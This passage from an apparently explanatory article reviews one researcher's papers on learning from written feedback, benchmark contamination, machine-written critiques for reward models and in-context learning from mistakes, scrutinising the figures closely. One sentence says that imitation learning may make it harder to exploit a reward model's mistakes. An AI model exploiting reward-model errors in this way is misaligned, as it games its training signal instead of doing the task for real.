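| None | 26% | 59% |
| MBPP's own solutions | 22% | 63% |
| InstructGPT's repairs, guided by its own comments | 25% | 59% |
| Annotators' repairs | 33% | 68% |
| ILF | 36% | 68% |

A gain of ten points from 78 examples is impressive. The abstract of the 2024 paper reports a rise from 22% to 36%, but 22% is the score after training on MBPP's solutions, which had made the model worse at single attempts. Chen and colleagues suggest that repairs are easier to learn from because they stay close to code the model would write anyway. The annotators' repairs share that advantage and account for seven of the ten points. ILF's three-point lead over them is small for a test of 100 tasks, and ILF also benefited from the 44 human repairs used to train the repairing model.

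The summarisation results do not fully fit this explanation. The refinements were again more predictable for GPT-3 than the human summaries were, but fine-tuning on refinements changed the model more, which surprised the team.

InstructGPT's comments were much less useful than people's. They averaged 24 words, compared with 69 for those written by people, and seven in a sample of 50 identified no errors, although all the programs were faulty. Using more of InstructGPT's comments helped only modestly. Chen and colleagues expected the gap to narrow as models improved.

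### Costs and limits

ILF is appealing in practice because criticising a text should be easier than writing a good one. But annotators took almost as long to comment on a short summary (182.5 seconds on average) as to write one (195.5 seconds). They could have made about three comparisons in the time it took to write one comment. Collecting the data and running the human evaluations cost $40,000. For code, annotators received $23 per example and took 27 minutes on average, which included repairing the code.

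Commenting on short summaries thus took nearly as long as writing them and gave nearly the same result. The method looks more promising for long programs or reports, where a reader may spot a fault in minutes that would take hours to fix. The papers did not test such cases, and Chen and colleagues list the short outputs as a limitation, along with the need for a separate scoring method for each task. The code results also give some reason for caution, because repairs failed more often when a comment covered several bugs.

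The team claims less for ILF in its post, *Imitation learning from Language Feedback*, than in the papers' abstracts. The abstract of the code paper describes ILF as more sample-efficient than training on demonstrations alone, but in the post the team acknowledges that the papers "do not demonstrate higher sample efficiency". The team also says in the post that ILF cannot simply replace RLHF. A trained reward model can score any number of new outputs, whereas ILF needs a new comment for each output it refines.

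According to the post, ILF may nevertheless be safer because it imitates chosen examples instead of maximising a reward. This should make it harder to exploit a reward model's mistakes, but the team did not test this. People also have to notice a fault before they can comment on it, so ILF depends on human judgement as much as RLHF does.

### Later work

These experiments used models from the early 2020s, and some of their limits soon mattered less. By the 2024 paper, Chen and colleagues could use GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write refinements with a few examples and no extra training. Having models write the comments was an obvious way to cut costs, and Anthropic had already done so in 2022. According to the team's post, the first stage of Anthropic's Constitutional AI method is a single round of ILF.

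A later paper by other researchers, *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), provides better evidence on efficiency. It compares training on written feedback with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm most often used in RLHF. The written-feedback method reduced toxic output more than PPO did, and it matched PPO on summarisation with only 20% of the samples.

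## Cohere, benchmark contamination and machine-written critiques, 2023–2026

Campos joined Cohere, which develops the Command family of language models, in 2023. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (Sainz, Campos and colleagues, 2023), written with former colleagues at HiTZ, listed him at the company by October of that year, and two papers from February 2025 still list him there. His papers from these years do not give his job title. Most are about training or testing language models, and he is not the first author of any of them. Researchers from Oxford and Imperial College London led two of the main papers while working at Cohere. As of January 2026, his latest paper in the ACL Anthology, an archive of NLP research, was from November 2025.

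### Contaminated benchmarks

A test measures a model's ability only if the model has not already seen the answers. Researchers used to ensure this by keeping test data out of training. That became difficult once they began using large models that other organisations had trained on trillions of words from the web, often without disclosing what text they had used.

Sainz and colleagues argue that data contamination, the presence of a benchmark's test material in a model's training data, makes a model look better than its rivals. They worry more that it can lead researchers to publish wrong conclusions and discard correct ones. Their main example is CoNLL-2003, a standard test of finding names in news text. They present evidence that several OpenAI models were trained on it, although a number of preprints and at least one conference paper had used it to evaluate such models.

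They classify contamination by what the model was trained on. For DoQA, training data would have guideline contamination if it included the team's instructions to crowdworkers, raw text contamination if it included the Stack Exchange replies, and annotation contamination if it included the dialogues with their answers.

Raw text contamination is hard to avoid. Campos's experiments with QuAC involved it, because QuAC's passages came from Wikipedia and so did much of BERT's training text. This may give a model some advantage, but it still has to find the answers. If the model was trained on the test answers, however, the result is worthless. Training only on a benchmark's training examples is less serious. Comparisons with other models trained on those examples remain fair, but nobody can claim that the model did the task without training for it. OpenAI, for instance, included parts of the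 training sets of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K, in GPT-4's training data.

Contamination can also happen after a model's release. Developers may retrain a commercial model on what users type, which includes the test questions of researchers who evaluate it. This is a drawback of learning from users, the aim of Campos's thesis. Sainz and colleagues say that this has already exposed test data, and point out that people can easily get such models to reproduce benchmarks. But a model's ability to reproduce a benchmark does not show whether the text came from users or from the original web data.

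If the training data is public, researchers can search it and report what percentage of the benchmark they find. For models with secret training data, Sainz and colleagues suggest a test of memorisation. The auditor gives the model *k* consecutive examples from the benchmark and checks whether it produces the next one. The degree of contamination is then

(examples the model reproduces) / (examples in the benchmark)

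A high value is strong evidence that a model trained on the benchmark, because a model is very unlikely to guess long stretches of a dataset word for word. But a model may have trained on a benchmark without being able to recite it, so a low value proves little. Sainz and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether such a model would still have an advantage.

They propose that researchers develop better detection methods, build a public registry of contamination cases, and use both to check their own experiments. They also want reviewers to look for contamination, and the field to have a way to flag published papers whose conclusions contamination undermines. Using only benchmarks with secret test answers would be simpler, but it would leave many tasks without a benchmark.

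### The CONDA registry

In 2024 Campos, Sainz, Agirre and four others organised the first Workshop on Data Contamination (CONDA). Its shared task was to build a registry of the kind the 2023 paper had called for. Anyone could propose an entry, and others could discuss it before the organisers accepted it. Each entry names a benchmark and a training corpus or model, gives the percentage of the benchmark that contributors found there, and links to the evidence.

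The first compilation was the *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024), with 566 entries from 23 contributors. Its abstract refers to 91 contaminated sources, but the main text gives 42 sources and 91 datasets, which fits the report's lists much better. The main text also counts 432 cases of contamination and 144 of no contamination, which add up to 576, not 566, so the totals are slightly unreliable. Of the 432 cases, 317 involved test sets, including those of popular benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K.

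An entry can show that part of a test set is in a particular corpus, and readers can check the evidence themselves. This is often reason enough to choose another benchmark. Evidence from prompting a model is less direct, because the auditor has to infer what was in the training data.

The registry's counts depend on where people have looked, so they don't measure how common contamination is. It lists 24 contaminated test sets for GPT-3 and one for Claude 3 Opus, but OpenAI had searched GPT-3's training data and published the results. A model with few entries may have had little scrutiny. Researchers also use different methods, with some looking for 13 consecutive words in common and others for 50 characters, and any overlap counts as contamination. Sainz and colleagues call the evidence "hardly comparable" for this reason.

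A registry entry also does not show how much contamination raised a score. For example, the registry records that MBPP, the benchmark in the New York study of code, appears in the Pile, a large public corpus that CodeGen was partly trained on. But CodeGen never solved about a third of MBPP's tasks, so it had clearly not memorised them all. Every version in that study also started from the same model, so contamination is unlikely to explain why ILF did better than the alternatives.

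*Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024), a study by other researchers, tried to measure directly how contamination affects scores. It compared several definitions of contamination across 13 benchmarks and seven models, and found that the effect may be much larger than developers had reported. The effect also varied with model size, so a registry entry cannot be used to correct every model's score by the same amount.

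### Machine-written critiques

At Cohere, Campos also returned to written feedback. In New York, he and his colleagues had used people's comments to produce better training examples. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) instead had language models write the comments and gave them to the reward model. They wanted to supply the reasons that preferences lack, because without them a reward model may learn to favour superficial features such as length.

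For each prompt *x*, the training data contains an answer that the annotator preferred, *y*₊, and one that the annotator rejected, *y*₋. A language model reads the prompt and one answer at a time, without knowing which was preferred, and writes a short paragraph on how helpful and correct it is. The developers attach these critiques, *c*₊ and *c*₋, to the answers and train the reward model r to minimise

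L = −log σ(r(*x*, *y*₊, *c*₊) − r(*x*, *y*₋, *c*₋) − *m*)

Here σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and the margin *m* is larger when the annotator thought one answer was much better. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the loss is about 0.20 with a margin of 0.5 and 0.69 with a margin of 2, so training pushes the scores further apart when one answer is clearly better.

The team trained reward models on 5,000 pairs of chatbot answers, using six critics and three starting models. The baselines used the same pairs without critiques. The main test was RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which the reward model must score the better answer higher, so guessing would get 50%. The table shows accuracy with three of the critics, averaged over the benchmark's four categories, weighted by size.

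| Critic | Llama 2 7B | Command 35B | Command R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2% | 62.9% | 77.8% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 44.6% | 63.9% | 66.8% |
| Command R+ | 61.4% | 69.0% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 65.1% | 74.7% | 77.2% |

Llama 2 7B and Command 35B are base models, which have had no training in following instructions. Critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised the accuracy of both by about 12 points according to the paper's category scores, though its text gives 16 and 14 points. Critiques from the smallest critic, Llama 2 7B Chat, lowered the accuracy of Llama 2 7B by almost nine points. InstructGPT's comments on code had been similarly disappointing in the earlier work in New York.

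All six critics, however, made Command R less accurate. This model is Command 35B after further training, including on preferences. Ye and colleagues list "limited improvement" from strong starting models as a limitation, which understates the problem. Command R without critiques was the most accurate reward model in the study, and a developer would normally start from the best model available.

The baselines were also weak. On ordinary chat, the two base models without critiques chose the better answer only 20% and 25% of the time, well below chance. They had apparently learned to favour a feature common in the worse answers. The paper reports that 10,000 pairs were enough to bring accuracy on chat to 91%, so 5,000 was probably too few to judge ordinary reward models fairly.

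Ye and colleagues' strongest claim is that one training pair with good critiques can be worth 40 without them. Command 35B needed about 90,000 pairs without critiques to match the accuracy it reached with 5,000 pairs and critiques from Command R+. Even 200,000 pairs without critiques did not match 5,000 with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo. But when the researchers also added Command R+'s critiques to larger training sets, the overall advantage had largely disappeared by 200,000 pairs.

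This comparison favours critiques, because the critic also comments on every answer in the test. A reward model could do well by adopting GPT-4 Turbo's assessment of each answer. To check for this, the team had Command R+ score answers itself from 0 to 10. It got only 7% of the reasoning pairs right, compared with 81% for the version of Command 35B that used Command R+'s critiques. However, ties counted as wrong, and there were probably many on such a coarse scale. The team reports no such check for GPT-4 Turbo, whose critiques helped most.

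The method also requires critiques at test time, so every output scored during RLHF would need its own critique, which would add computation. Ye and colleagues did not use their reward models to train a language model, so the study does not show whether the greater accuracy would lead to better outputs.

### Mistakes without explanations

*No Need for Explanations* (Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues, 2025), another study from Cohere, found that explanations of mistakes made models worse at mathematics. The study concerned in-context learning, in which a model learns from examples in its prompt without changes to its parameters. The figures below are from the paper's first version, *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, released in February 2025.

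Each prompt contained eight solved problems, in one of three formats. The first had only correct step-by-step solutions. The second added a wrong solution to each problem and an explanation of the mistake, written by GPT-4. The third kept the wrong solutions but left out the explanations. In one problem, a box holds four bags of twenty 20-calorie cookies. The wrong solution correctly calculates 400 calories per bag but then divides by four instead of multiplying. The correct solution, which gives 1,600 calories, comes straight after it, so a model can infer the mistake by comparing the two.

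The team tested seven models, including four versions of Cohere's Command R and R+, on four mathematics datasets. The models had to solve new problems, correct wrong solutions, and judge whether solutions were right. On one dataset they also judged individual steps. Wrong solutions without explanations worked better than correct solutions alone in 85% of the 91 combinations of model, dataset and task, and better than wrong solutions with explanations in 88%.

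Including unexplained mistakes in the prompt produced modest average gains. Accuracy on new problems was 1.6 percentage points higher than with correct solutions alone and 1.9 points higher than with explained mistakes. For correcting wrong solutions, the gains were 4.4 and 2.2 points. Results for individual models varied much more. On GSM8K's school arithmetic problems, the original Command R+ solved 69.7% with correct solutions alone, 76.0% with explained mistakes and 79.9% with unexplained ones. But on the ASDiv dataset, the original Command R's accuracy fell from 77.6% to 70.1% when the prompt included unexplained mistakes.

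Adding wrong solutions also makes a prompt longer, which might help by itself, so the team tested prompts with 14 correct solutions, about as long as those with eight correct and eight wrong ones. The prompts with wrong solutions still worked better in more than 80% of cases, which is good evidence that models can use the contrast between a right and a wrong solution. The evidence against explanations in general is weaker, since GPT-4 wrote all the explanations and better ones might have helped.

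The team also had four annotators rate 300 explanations that models wrote when judging solutions, from 0 (poor) to 2 (good). Models that had seen explained mistakes averaged 1.01, those that had seen unexplained mistakes 0.98, and those that had seen only correct solutions 0.68. Adding explanations to the example mistakes therefore made almost no difference to how well models explained mistakes. Alazraki and colleagues call the models' explanations high-quality, although an average of about 1 means only "fair". In the final version of the paper, they conclude that explanations "over-constrain the model" and examine whether the model fits its answers too closely to the explanations it has seen.

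This result is compatible with the one on critiques because the explanations were used differently. Ye and colleagues trained the reward model to use a critique of the answer it was scoring. Alazraki and colleagues gave models explanations of mistakes in eight other problems, with no training. An explanation of a wrong calculation about cookies may not help much with a problem about trains, while a critique of the solution to the train problem could point directly to the error.

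Models in the mathematics study still wrote critiques, since they had to write an explanation before giving a verdict on a solution, whichever examples they had seen. The study is evidence against putting explanations in the examples, but it does not test whether a model judges better when it first explains its reasoning. The results also do not count against ILF, which used comments on the specific output that needed improvement.

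### Other work from the Cohere years

*From Tools to Teammates* (Rakotonirina, Hamdy and colleagues, 2025) introduced MemoryCode, a test in which a mentor gives a new employee simple coding instructions, such as how to begin function names, over as many as 100 sessions that also contain much irrelevant information. GPT-4o, Command R+ and three sizes of Llama 3.1 all did well on single instructions, but in histories of more than 15 sessions even GPT-4o, the best of them, scored only 0.30 out of 1. Command R+ also did badly when it received only the instructions and updates, so finding them among irrelevant text was not the main difficulty. All five models date from 2024, and the result may not hold for current ones.

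In *When to Retrieve* (2024), Labruna, Campos and his former adviser Azkune introduced Adapt-LLM, a method for teaching a model when to look information up. They had Llama 2 answer questions from memory, then used the results to train it to answer directly when it could answer correctly and to request a search when it could not. On PopQA, a set of questions about both well-known and obscure subjects, the version trained on SQuAD got 38.2% right, compared with 21.2% for a model that never searched and 36.6% for one that always did.

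Campos also continued to work on languages other than English. He co-authored a 2024 study of up to eight million Basque tweets, which found changes in users' political leanings during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2025 Forcada Rodríguez, Perez-de-Vinaspre and colleagues, including Campos, asked five Llama-based models to recommend occupations, with prompts in English, Spanish and German that varied the person's country and pronouns. Some models treated genders or countries equally when the team looked at each separately, but still showed bias on particular combinations of the two.
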